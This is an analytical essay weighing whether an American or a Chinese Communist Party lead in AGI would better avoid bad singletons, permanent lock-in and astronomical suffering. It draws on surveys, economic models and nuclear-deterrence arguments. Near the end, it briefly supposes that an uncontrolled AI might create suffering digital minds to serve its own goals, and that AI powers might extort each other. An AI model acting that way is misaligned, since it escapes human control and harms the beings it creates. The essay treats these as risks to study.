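The chance of a benevolent singleton depends on how likely a country's lead is to produce a singleton and how likely that singleton is to be benevolent. Suppose a CCP lead has a 40% chance of producing a singleton, which would be benevolent in 10% of cases, and an American lead has a 15% chance of producing one, which would be benevolent in 20% of cases. A CCP lead then has a 4% chance of producing a benevolent singleton and a 36% chance of producing one that isn't benevolent, compared with 3% and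 12% for an American lead. With these invented figures, both kinds of singleton are likelier under a CCP lead, as momom2 thought, even though a CCP singleton is only half as likely to be benevolent.

### Many kinds of singleton

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) says the agency at the top of such a world order can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and control major matters such as taxes and the division of territory.

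A world dictatorship would be a singleton, but so would a democratic world republic. A singleton could also be a superintelligent machine that guarantees security and otherwise leaves people alone, or a moral code that requires its followers to favour one another. Once enough people followed the code and could detect cheats, everyone else would have an interest in joining.

Bostrom thinks any singleton could solve problems of global coordination, such as arms races or a wasteful scramble for resources in space. The danger is that "all the eggs are in one basket". When a single country adopts a ruinous policy today, its rivals overtake it, some of its people leave, and better ideas arrive from abroad. None of this could happen under a bad singleton, because no country would be outside its control.

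### Whether AGI would give one country that much power

A country could become a singleton by force if AGI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks AGI might do this. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his view that if AI improves explosively, "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because AI could go from roughly human-level to far superhuman in that time.

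Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to one country becoming the single ruling power. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a "subnuclear dominance" that would let a country subdue its adversaries in most ways but leave nuclear deterrence intact. Only what it calls a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals at the country's mercy, would make that country the single ruling power. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) adds that, to give a country a decisive military advantage, superintelligence would have to remove a nuclear rival's ability to credibly threaten retaliation. It also says that AI might give nobody such an advantage if it spread gradually through many economies, as steam power did.

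AI could threaten nuclear deterrence by locating a rival's weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes how AI-based intelligence could find warheads, missiles and submarines, making a disarming first strike more feasible. Nuclear powers might become more willing to launch at the first ambiguous warning if they merely believed a rival could do this. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large enough lead could let one power disarm its rivals.

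Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who study AI and nuclear strategy, are more sceptical. Winter-Levy told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that deterrence is a key check on what even a technologically powerful state can impose on weaker ones. Their interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, said in a summary that even a first strike that was 95% effective would be a gamble. Such a strike would leave China with about 30 of its roughly 600 warheads. If each warhead were a separate target and an attacker had an independent 99.9% chance of destroying each one, it would have only a 55% chance of destroying them all. But the failures might not be independent. One breakthrough in tracking submarines could expose every submarine at once, and missile defences could stop some of the surviving weapons.

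A country might also gain a decisive advantage by outgrowing everyone else. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from the idea that AGI turns output into more labour, which produces more output, so that larger economies grow faster. If Y₀ is an economy's starting size and k a constant, its output at time t is

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t).

If two economies follow this rule and one starts twice as large as the other, the larger will be three times the size of the smaller when it has doubled. It will be 11 times the size when it has grown tenfold, and 101 times when it has grown a hundredfold.

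Forethought thinks a country would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world, because other countries could pool their resources through trade. The United States has about a quarter, but its share could reach about 70% if AI raised it as much as the Industrial Revolution raised Britain's. Copying is a bigger obstacle, because followers can adopt inventions without repeating the research. Forethought tentatively concludes that the United States or China could outgrow the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep technology from spreading. One reply to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* is that people leak, spy and copy at human speed, which may be too slow to keep up. If a leader advanced 100 times as fast as usual, a rival that needed six months to copy an invention would by then be 50 years of ordinary progress behind.

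Industrial capacity might also help a country that is behind in AI. China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. If an American AGI needed factories to make robots, many of the suitable ones would be in China. Forethought expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study, models when an early lead in AI fades and when it grows. In each simulation, the leader has an advantage in technology, deployment and hardware that lasts between three months and two years. Imitation then shrinks the gap, while experience from using AI improves the technology and the income pays for more hardware. Across thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions, some leads disappeared and others grew into extreme dominance. Dominance could arise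 even if AI never improved itself, but a follower that responded early had a much better chance of preventing it. Sytsma assumes that AGI can fully replace human workers and stays under control, so the simulations cannot measure how likely dominance is in reality.

These conditions somewhat support the idea that a CCP lead is more likely to produce a singleton. American companies compete to sell their technology abroad, and a government that tried to stop them would face lawsuits and lobbying. The party could order Chinese companies to stop and expect them to obey, as it showed when it restricted rare earth exports in 2025. So far, though, it has let Chinese companies give away the weights of their best models, which spreads the technology quickly.

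### What would make a singleton permanent

A singleton's values could still change. *What is lock-in?* quotes the physicist Jess Riedel's definition of lock-in, which therefore requires both that there is an AGI singleton and that its values stay the same over time. A world republic that kept holding free elections would meet only the first condition.

The economist Bryan Caplan examined how long tyranny could last in his 2008 chapter "The Totalitarian Threat". A totalitarian government tries to control nearly all of its people's lives, including their beliefs. According to extracts in Econlib's *What the Future Holds*, Caplan thought the best thing about such regimes was that the main ones "did not last very long". He asked whether this was inherent in them or only luck. The usual causes of their end, which *Stable totalitarianism* gives as war, resistance and failed succession, all depend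 on conditions that AGI could change:

| What ended or softened the regime | Example | What AGI could change |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler's death | China after Mao died in 1976 | AI systems could go on applying the ruler's values |
| A successor who wanted reform | Mikhail Gorbachev in the Soviet Union | AI could screen successors or replace them |
| Revolt | Romania in 1989, when the army changed sides | Soldiers and police could be machines that stay loyal |
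| Defeat in war | Nazi Germany in 1945 | A singleton would have no rival strong enough to defeat it |

Caplan considered succession the most important problem. A regime lasts only if each new leader believes in it. But while freer countries exist, it must let future leaders learn from them or fall behind. Gorbachev travelled in Western Europe before he came to power and noticed how much better people lived there. Under a world government, future leaders would have nothing to compare their system with. Caplan therefore named two great dangers: technology that solves the succession problem, and movement towards world government.

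Econlib (2008) quotes Caplan's estimate of a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and then last for at least a thousand years. Caplan called this guesswork. Over a millennium, a small change in a regime's yearly risk of falling greatly changes its chance of surviving. A regime with a 1% risk each year has about a 37% chance of surviving a century but only a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving a millennium. If AGI cut the yearly risk to 0.001%, the chance of surviving a millennium would be 99%.

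In "AGI and Lock-in" (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman describe how AGI could let an institution preserve its founders' values. The institution could store a detailed description of those values in many places and correct any copying errors, much as computers already do with files. AGI systems would carry out the values. The institution could consult AI systems that reproduced the founders' judgement on questions they hadn't foreseen, and it could restore earlier versions of any system that had drifted. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think such an institution could last for millions or even trillions of years if most of the world's economic and military power backed it.

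The method assumes people have solved alignment, because it requires AI that reliably follows the values it is given. Such AI would preserve a liberal constitution as faithfully as a dictator's wishes. Founders could leave room for correction by fixing only a few rules, such as a ban on seizing power, and letting later generations decide the rest. How much room they left would probably matter more than how kind they were, because even kind founders would make moral mistakes.

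### The case for a benevolent CCP

One commenter under Tomás B.'s post expected the CCP to share AGI's wealth more equally than the United States would, and thought equal distribution at least 100 times as important as American free speech. The best evidence for that expectation is the fall in Chinese poverty. According to the World Bank, nearly 800 million people in China rose above $1.90 a day over four decades, almost three quarters of the worldwide reduction in extreme poverty. Much of this came from market reforms, but under Xi the party also sent officials to poor villages with targets to meet, and moved millions of people out of remote areas. A party that can do this could presumably also distribute the output of AGI.

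The Chinese government can also keep to a plan for decades. China opened its first high-speed railway line in 2008 and now has more high-speed track than the rest of the world combined. A benevolent single ruling power would need that persistence for projects that take generations. But persistence is useful for any purpose, so it counts towards benevolence only if the plans are good.

In 2021 Xi began to promote "common prosperity", a campaign against inequality. The technology companies Alibaba and Tencent each pledged 100 billion yuan, then about $15 billion, to support it. The government also announced trials of a wider property tax, which would have required the rich to give money to the state by law, but has not carried them out. China's statistics office puts the country's Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all incomes are equal and 1 if one person receives all the income, at about 0.47.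 The American figure is about 0.39 after taxes and benefits. The two figures are calculated differently, but China does not appear to be the more equal country.

Replying to the commenter under Tomás B.'s post, Jackson Wagner wrote that Xi does seem to believe in equality and dignity for ordinary people, but opposes "welfarism", tells the young to endure hardship and prefers investing in industry to helping consumers. Wagner suggested that wealth from AGI might change Xi's mind if his opposition came from worries about the budget. But in the August 2021 speech that launched the campaign, Xi said that even when China was more developed and richer, it should not promise too much, because welfarism encourages idleness.

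China's treatment of old people in the countryside is a better test of its benevolence than the fall in poverty. After AGI, a government might have to decide how much to give people whose work it no longer needs, and in China those people could not vote it out. Rural pensioners are already close to that position. In 2023 their average state pension was a little over 200 yuan (about $30) a month, although the poorest could also claim a small allowance. The American federal payment for poor old people was up to $914 a month, about 30 times as much, while average income was about six times as high. The main reason for the American payment's size may be that elderly Americans vote in large numbers. If so, an American singleton might become less generous once it no longer needed votes.

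### Xinjiang and Hong Kong

From 2017, the authorities in Xinjiang, in western China, detained an estimated one million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims without trial. Police used a computer system to choose people for investigation, based on combined data from checkpoints, phones and informants. The region's birth rate fell by about half in two years as officials enforced birth limits with sterilisation and contraceptive devices. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that the detentions might be crimes against humanity.

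The Chinese government says that the camps in Xinjiang were vocational schools, set up to prevent terrorism after several deadly attacks, and that all the students had graduated by the end of 2019. This defence is worrying even if some officials believed it, because they would have thought they were helping the detainees by teaching them Mandarin and a trade and curing them of extremism. A single ruling power could cause immense suffering while sincerely believing itself benevolent, and its victims would have nobody else to appeal to.

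Hong Kong shows how the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) treats a promise that nobody can enforce. In a 1984 treaty with Britain, China promised the territory a high degree of autonomy for 50 years after its return in 1997. After huge and sometimes violent protests in 2019, Beijing imposed a national security law and then cut the directly elected seats in the legislature from 35 of 70 to 20 of 90. Courts have since jailed dozens of opposition politicians. Beijing says that it restored order and that the treaty gives Britain no say. But foreigners in a CCP-led world would want something close to what Hong Kong had, a written guarantee that they could keep their own way of life, and Hong Kong's guarantee lasted less than half of the promised 50 years.

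### A comfortable future without moral progress

OscarD took a position between these extremes, predicting fairly high average welfare but little moral progress. He reasoned that the persecution of today's minorities, though tragic, would affect a tiny share of the trillions of people who might live later. Central planning might also work better, because a superintelligence could process the information that markets now process and warn planners of blunders like the Great Leap Forward.

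OscarD thought, though, that the best futures may require moral ideas that nobody holds yet. He believed that most recent moral progress, such as greater concern for peasants, women and ethnic minorities, began in the West and reached China later, if at all. He blamed the party's system for this rather than Chinese culture, because Taiwan shares much of that culture and has become liberal and open to new ideas.

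In 1950 the Chinese Communist Party banned arranged marriages, child brides and concubines, and gave women an equal right to divorce, when married women in much of Western Europe still lacked basic legal rights. A powerful ruler can impose moral reforms faster than a democracy might adopt them. But the party has been much less tolerant of reforms that begin outside it. Police detained five feminists in 2015 for planning to hand out stickers against sexual harassment, and in 2024 a court sentenced Huang Xueqin, a journalist who had helped women report harassment, to five years in prison. A single ruling power of this kind could improve the world in ways its leaders already favoured, but it would have trouble discovering where they were wrong.

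If OscarD is right, a CCP lead has little chance of a very good outcome, and half of the variance claim is false. In the earlier example, lead B had a 19% chance of the best outcome. Cutting that to 2% and moving the other 17 percentage points to the middling outcome lowers B's average from 41.6 to 31.4, ten points below lead A's. B's variance falls from about 2,053 to 1,370, still well above A's 373, but nearly all of the remaining spread comes from the risk of disaster.

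A defender of the variance claim can answer that OscarD describes the most likely CCP future, while the claim concerns unlikely extremes. A future leader might use absolute power to open up the political system, as Chiang Ching-kuo began to do in Taiwan in the 1980s. But Chiang faced a growing opposition and depended on American support. A ruler with AGI would face neither pressure, so any reform would have to be voluntary.

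### Would an American singleton do better?

The United States can start and stop redistributing money quickly. In 2021 Congress raised payments to families with children, and child poverty fell to 5.2%, the lowest rate on record. The increase expired at the end of that year, and in 2022 the rate was 12.4%. Voters could have demanded more, so democracy gives poor people a chance of help but doesn't guarantee it. If an American group made its power permanent between two such changes, the policy in force at the time might last.

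If the singleton's rulers came from the AI laboratories, their aims might matter more than Congress's. Jackson Wagner, commenting under Tomás B.'s post, found the American leaders' aims encouraging. Sam Altman has long supported a basic income and helped fund a study that gave 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years. Dario Amodei has written at length about using AI to cure diseases and help poor countries develop. Wagner saw nothing comparable from DeepSeek, though he accepted that the Americans might be posturing.

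Promises to share future wealth are weak evidence of what will happen once it arrives, and OpenAI has already changed one. It used to cap investors' profits, at 100 times their money for the earliest, so that its nonprofit parent would receive the rest if AGI created vast wealth. In October 2025 OpenAI removed the cap and gave the nonprofit a stake of about 26%. That stake could still be worth an enormous amount, but under the old rules the nonprofit would have received nearly all of an extreme windfall of the kind a singleton would have.

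Foreigners would have more reason than Americans to worry. In 2003 the United States set up PEPFAR, a programme against HIV, which the US government credits with saving about 25 million lives, mostly in Africa, among people who could offer little in return. But in 2025 the Trump administration cancelled more than 80% of the foreign aid agency's programmes and closed the agency. China gives less in grants and lends more, though in December 2024 it dropped its tariffs on goods from the poorest countries that have diplomatic relations with it. Neither record suggests that foreigners could count on a fair share of the wealth from AGI.

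Another American, commenting on Tomás B.'s post, wanted a world government with a proportionally elected parliament. The commenter thought that the CCP would never accept one, but that many Americans would find it consistent with their country's founding ideals. Such a government would be a singleton accountable to everyone it ruled. But Americans would elect only about 4% of its members and Chinese people about 17%, and no American administration has offered to share power on such terms. Neither the United States nor China has joined the International Criminal Court, and the United States has imposed sanctions on its judges.

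### Benevolent to whom?

About four fifths of the world's people live in neither country. Gallup surveyed opinion of both powers in more than 130 countries in 2025 and found median approval of 36% for China's leadership and 31% for that of the United States, with more people disapproving than approving of each. A year earlier, the medians were 32% for China and 39% for the United States.

Pew Research Center's results from spring 2025 were more favourable to the United States. In the median country, 49% of people had a favourable view of the United States and 36% of China, while 34% had confidence in Donald Trump and 25% in Xi. Pew surveyed about 25 countries, many of them rich or allied with the United States, whereas Gallup covers far more of Africa and Asia. Pew also asked about the countries themselves, while Gallup asked about their leaders.

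Such answers are weak evidence of how either country would act with AGI. Gallup's median approval of American leadership fell from 48% in 2016 to 30% in 2017 and recovered to 45% in 2021, so it mostly depends on who is president. People who live under censorship may also know little about China's record or their own government's dealings with it. But supporters of each side claim that the rest of the world would welcome its leadership, and the surveys do test that claim. In the median country, neither power has the approval of half the population.

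A Nigerian or a Chilean who distrusts both China and the United States could reasonably try to make any singleton less likely, by keeping AI technology spreading and nuclear deterrence intact. But they would also give up the benefits Bostrom hoped a singleton could bring. Several countries with AGI and no authority above them might keep racing each other, and the same spread of technology would put dangerous systems in more hands.

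## The risk of suffering on a vast scale

The comment behind the argument from variance said that a CCP lead makes one very bad outcome, s-risk, more likely. People who study s-risks use the term for something narrower than a terrible future. *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor for the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives the usual definition. It defines an s-risk as a possible event that would cause "cosmically significant" suffering, meaning suffering that is large compared with all the suffering people should expect the future to contain.

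Human extinction alone is not an s-risk, because the dead do not suffer. *S-risks*, an introduction on the EA Forum, distinguishes the two by scope and severity. Extinction takes life from everyone who would otherwise have lived, while an s-risk could affect even more beings and make their lives worse than no life at all.

Ordinary tyranny also falls short of the definition. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus, Clare Harris and colleagues, 2026) describes how North Korea's government keeps most of its 26 million people in misery. But farms kill more animals than that in a few hours. Suffering on a cosmic scale would probably require settling space or creating digital minds (computer programs with feelings). Nobody knows whether digital minds are possible.

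A future can contain an s-risk and still be good overall. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay gives the example of a future with 10²⁵ unhappy beings and 10³⁵ happy ones, or one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones. The two extremes in the variance comment could therefore occur together, since a CCP singleton might treat every human well and still run enormous numbers of suffering digital workers.

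DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, follows the researcher Tobias Baumann in sorting s-risks by cause:

- **Incidental** s-risks are side effects of some other goal. For example, scientists might run detailed simulations of evolution in which simulated animals suffer.
- **Agential** s-risks involve deliberate harm, for instance by a vengeful ruler who controls powerful AI.
- **Natural** s-risks arise without anyone's involvement. Wild animals die of hunger and disease on Earth, and the same could happen on many other planets if nobody chose to prevent it.

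### Cruel leaders

DiGiovanni cites a 2020 paper by Althaus and Baumann on the danger from malevolent leaders. Althaus, Harris and colleagues use "malevolent" for people with strong tendencies towards narcissism, psychopathy, sadism or Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). Such people may value others' suffering for its own sake. Ambition alone would not lead to an s-risk of this kind, because a ruler who wants only power has no reason to create suffering that doesn't help secure it.

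Althaus, Harris and colleagues include Mao among the leaders with strong malevolent traits, but he came to power through a civil war. The Communist Party has since promoted its leaders through decades of official posts, which gives other officials time to observe them. That may filter out impulsive people better than cold and manipulative ones, who are often good at pleasing superiors. American presidential candidates face public scrutiny, but the founders of AI companies face nothing comparable. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that the danger of an AI-enabled coup may be especially high in the United States, where a few companies have the strongest systems and some of their leaders have shown erratic judgement.

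In a comment on Tomás B.'s post, Jackson Wagner compared the two countries' current leaders. He thought Xi Jinping had a broadly humanist outlook and was not an obvious psychopath. He gave Donald Trump one or one and a half points out of three, with one point each for having a humanist outlook, not being a psychopath and not being a "destructive idiot". Wagner still leaned towards the United States, partly because its president faces more checks. He also thought the police state in Xinjiang went beyond anything the United States had done to its own citizens. That claim is defensible for recent decades but not for all of American history, since the country held about four million people in slavery in 1860.

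These are a distant observer's impressions, and they concern two men who may no longer be in office when somebody builds AGI. No reliable evidence shows that one country's top leaders are crueller by temperament than the other's. The countries differ in how easily other people could remove a cruel leader, and AGI could shrink that difference.

### Fanatical movements

Fanatics can do as much harm as sadists, even if they don't enjoy it. Althaus, Harris and colleagues define ideological fanaticism by three features: absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. They think malevolent people are often self-centred enough to accept a deal, whereas fanatics may reject every compromise as betrayal.

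By their count, fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. In the mass violence they analysed, totalitarian regimes were responsible for about 60% of the deaths, other authoritarian regimes for 30% and democracies for less than 3%. Mao's China is one of the main contributors to the totalitarian total, even though the count excludes the famine after the Great Leap Forward because they consider those deaths unintended.

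A tally of mass killings by type of regime can miss support from abroad. A reader commenting on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* pointed to Western encouragement of the Indonesian killings of 1965 and 1966. The reader argued that danger can also come from confident, seemingly rational worldviews whose followers consider them universal and benevolent.

Today's Chinese government is much less fanatical than Mao's. Among authoritarian states, Althaus, Harris and colleagues consider only Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan clearly fanatical. They describe the CCP as pragmatic and free of the religious fanaticism they fear most, although it enforces ideological conformity. They guess that 5% to 25% of the party's more than 100 million members are true believers.

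In a 2023 survey, about 20% of US adults agreed that God has called Christians to "exercise dominion over all areas of American society". This result is not comparable to the figure for belief in communism, which is a guess, and neither shows support for violence.

How easily a fanatical group could use the state for its own purposes may matter more. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that an autocrat who wants total control can strengthen the machinery of control that already exists, whereas the enemies of a democracy must first dismantle its checks. This is a reason to expect a higher risk under a CCP lead, but only while the American checks remain in place.

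### Support for eternal punishment

Fanatics with advanced AI might want to punish their enemies without end. To find out how common such wishes are, Althaus, Harris and colleagues surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries. Participants used a seven-point scale to say how far they agreed with three statements:

- If hell did not exist, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever".
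- The world should have a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever.
- The participant would create such a system if they could.

Participants also said how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, choosing from 11 options that ended with "Forever". Then they used a slider to say what percentage of all people deserve unbearable pain forever. The researchers called a response "consistent and concerning" if the person agreed with the statement, chose "Forever" and set the slider to at least 1%.

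| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| We should create hell | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have such a system | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system | 7–11% | 16–23% |

A co-author later gave figures of about 16–19% for China and 10–14% for the United States. This gap of five or six percentage points is smaller than the gap between some other countries in the table.

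The percentages cover only 1,084 of the participants. The researchers excluded people who failed either of two attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly or gave an implausible age. They also excluded anyone who gave seriously inconsistent answers, such as that 80% of people deserve extremely happy lives and 60% deserve endless pain.

A reader noticed a table in which a quarter of Chinese participants seemed to believe that at least 58% of humanity deserves eternal pain, and suspected that many had answered at random. One of the authors replied that the table included almost everyone, whatever the quality of their answers. After the exclusions, a quarter of Chinese participants put the share at 10% or more. The reader responded that such a large change suggested the Chinese participants had been less careful, so the remaining answers might also be less reliable.

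Harris, who analysed the data, replied that people choosing at random would rarely meet all three conditions. A rough calculation supports her. Someone answering at random would have a 3 in 7 chance of agreeing, a 1 in 11 chance of choosing "Forever" and a 99% chance of setting the slider to at least 1%. The chance of all three is about 4%, well below the rate in either country, so random answers would probably lower the Chinese figure. Harris also found that the results changed little when she removed all the attention checks.

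People who agree with almost any statement are a more serious problem, because they could meet all three conditions without holding the view. In the samples from China, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, between 51% and 57% agreed with the statement about creating hell, compared with 18% to 20% in the American and British samples. But many of those who agreed gave other answers inconsistent with it. In Pakistan, where the data were worst, 51% agreed with the statement and only about 11% met all three conditions.

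The researchers also recruited the American and British participants through one company, Prolific, and the others through another, Positly. Some of the gap may come from differences between the two companies' participants. In the American Prolific sample, 39% were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14% in an American sample from Positly, which was closer to the general population.

Chance could also explain the gap. If about 180 of the 1,084 respondents came from each country, the 5.5-point gap would have a margin of error of about seven points. The survey is therefore weak evidence that Chinese people are more punitive than Americans. It is better evidence that a disturbing minority in both countries endorses endless torture, at least when answering an online questionnaire.

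### From public attitudes to rulers

Some people draw the opposite conclusion from religion, because belief in eternal punishment has deeper roots in the West. Stays in Buddhist hells are temporary, while the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas wrote that the blessed in heaven would rejoice in the punishment of the wicked. But if the survey is right, this difference does not make Chinese people less punitive, since most people in China are atheists or agnostics. Christian doctrine may also discourage people from building a hell. Althaus, Harris and colleagues know of no serious theologian who has advocated building one, and most believers would regard it as usurping God's judgement.

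Both countries punish people harshly. Amnesty International believes that China executes thousands of people a year, more than the rest of the world combined, though the number is a state secret. The United States keeps more than 50,000 people in prison for life without parole. Neither practice comes close to an s-risk, and both governments defend these punishments partly as a way to protect the public.

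A more basic objection is that a few rulers would decide how to use AGI, and ordinary people's opinions are weak evidence of what those rulers want. Suppose, unrealistically, that rulers are a random sample of the public, and that 17.5% of Chinese people and 12% of Americans want eternal punishment. Those are then the chances that a lone ruler in each country wants it. If seven rulers vote independently and the majority decides, the chance that they choose it falls to about 2% in China and 0.5% in the United States. On these assumptions, a lone American ruler is about six times as likely to choose eternal punishment as a Chinese committee of seven, so the number of people who share power matters far more than their nationality.

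Rulers are not a random sample of the population, and people may endorse things in a survey that they would never do. Still, support for creating hell correlated modestly (about 0.25 to 0.37) with sadism and several signs of fanaticism. Althaus, Harris and colleagues also point out that powerful AI could make carrying out a wish almost as easy as answering a questionnaire.

### Animals and digital minds

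An incidental s-risk can arise from indifference, without any cruelty. Farm animals provide the best available evidence of how a society treats feeling beings with no political power. According to DiGiovanni, the number of land animals killed for meat each year worldwide has grown from at least 10 billion in 1970 to about 70 billion.

Rounded figures from the US Department of Agriculture, China's National Bureau of Statistics and the UN Food and Agriculture Organization give this picture for the early 2020s:

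| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Poultry killed each year | nearly 10 billion | about 17 billion |
| Poultry killed per person | about 28 | about 12 |
| Pigs killed each year | about 130 million | about 700 million |
| Pigs killed per person | about 0.4 | about 0.5 |
| Meat supply per person each year | about 125 kg | about 65 kg |

China kills more animals in total, but per person the United States kills more than twice as many birds and consumes nearly twice as much meat. Counting fish would widen the difference in totals, because China produces more than half of the world's farmed fish and shellfish by weight. Chinese meat consumption per person has risen more than fourfold since 1980, so part of the present per-person gap may reflect lower incomes in China rather than greater compassion.

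Both countries farm animals intensively. Most American chickens live in crowded sheds that hold tens of thousands of birds, and a company in the Chinese province of Hubei raises pigs in a 26-storey building.

American law protects animals somewhat better than Chinese law. China has no general national law against cruelty to animals, although scholars proposed one in 2009. Every US state has one, but many of these state laws exempt common farming practices. The federal Animal Welfare Act doesn't cover animals raised for food, and officials don't apply the federal humane slaughter law to poultry, which make up nearly all the land animals that Americans slaughter. In 2020, World Animal Protection, a campaigning charity, gave the United States a D and China an E on a scale from A to G.

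The clearest American advantage is that citizens can change the rules against an industry's wishes. In 2018 Californians voted to ban the sale of eggs and pork from animals kept in very small spaces, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in 2023. *Risks of astronomical suffering (s-risks)* describes efforts to "expand the moral circle", so that future civilisations are less willing to make animals or digital minds suffer for other ends. Campaigners can organise such efforts more freely in the United States than in China. But after decades of this freedom, Americans still eat more meat per person than almost anyone else, so open debate does not guarantee that concern for animals will prevail.

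Either country might also neglect the suffering of digital minds, because that suffering might be profitable and hard to recognise. Anthropic has a research programme on whether AI systems could have welfare, and in 2025 it let some of its models end abusive conversations. No leading Chinese laboratory seems to have announced anything similar. However, Idaho and Utah have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. Anthropic's precautions are a small sign of concern, and they might be dropped if the economy depended on digital workers.

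The leading country's values would make no difference if nobody controlled the AI. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay warns that an indifferent AI might create suffering minds for even a slight benefit to its own goals, though it accepts that such an AI might also create happy ones. A country that is better at controlling AI reduces this danger, but its success also makes more of the future depend on its rulers, so better alignment does not reduce every s-risk.

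### Threats between AI powers

An AI power could also threaten to create suffering to extort a rival. A government that cares about digital minds might give in to a threat to torture a trillion of them, whereas an indifferent one would ignore it. Greater concern for digital minds could therefore make a country a more attractive target.

The suffering would follow if the victim refused to give in and the other side, to protect its reputation, carried out its threat. Althaus, Harris and colleagues think this is especially likely with fanatics, whose threats are easier to believe than their promises. A victim who doubts that giving in will bring safety has less reason to do it.

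This route requires at least two powers. If a CCP lead left a single power in control of the world, this danger would disappear, but a narrow lead by either country would leave a rival to threaten. In January 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 74% chance that several powers would share control after transformative AI arrives, according to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*.

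Neither country's record makes it clearly more likely than the other to use extortion. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. The United States has made no such promise, and President Eisenhower publicly raised the possibility of using them against China in 1955. But China detained two Canadians days after Canada arrested an executive of the Chinese company Huawei in 2018, and freed them on the day she left for home. These examples concern human lives and national interests, and they give little idea of how an AI acting for either government would bargain.

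DiGiovanni recommends research into AI designs that are less prone to destructive conflict. This would reduce the danger whichever country leads.

### How large the gap would have to be

Nobody appears to have published estimates of the chance of an s-risk under a Chinese lead and under an American one. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay calls the overall probability "difficult to assess" and gives no figure, but it argues that many unlikely routes can add up to a substantial risk. For example, 20 independent routes with a 0.1% chance each add up to about 2%. Routes that are equally likely under both leads, such as suffering among wild animals, increase the total but don't affect which country would be safer.

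The gap needed to prefer an American lead depends on how bad the suffering would be and on what a CCP lead offers in return. In the earlier example, lead B had a chance of the best outcome (+100) that was 14 percentage points higher than lead A's, and the middling outcome was worth +40. The extra chance of the best outcome adds 0.14 × 60 = 8.4 to B's average. If an s-risk has a value of −D and would replace the middling outcome, the extra probability that cancels this advantage is

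8.4/(40 + D).

| Value of the s-risk | Extra probability needed under the CCP lead |
|---|---|
| −100 | 6 percentage points |
| −1,000 | 0.8 points |
| −10,000 | 0.08 points |
| −1,000,000 | 0.0008 points |

If a CCP lead has no better chance of an excellent future than a US lead, any extra probability of an s-risk counts against it. Even a tiny difference in that probability greatly widens the spread of outcomes. For example, moving 0.1 percentage points of probability from lead A's middling outcome to one worth −1,000 raises the variance of lead A's outcomes from about 373 to 1,457.

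The argument from variance can therefore succeed with a gap far too small to measure. That makes it hard to refute, but also hard to support, because an equally small error in the other direction would reverse the conclusion. DiGiovanni thinks the worst s-risks are much less likely than human extinction. If the chance of one is 0.1% under an American lead and one and a half times as high under a CCP lead, roughly the ratio between the two countries in the survey, the gap is 0.05 percentage points. This is too small to cancel B's advantage if the s-risk is worth −10,000 but more than enough if it is worth −100,000, and nothing known about either government can settle which value is right.
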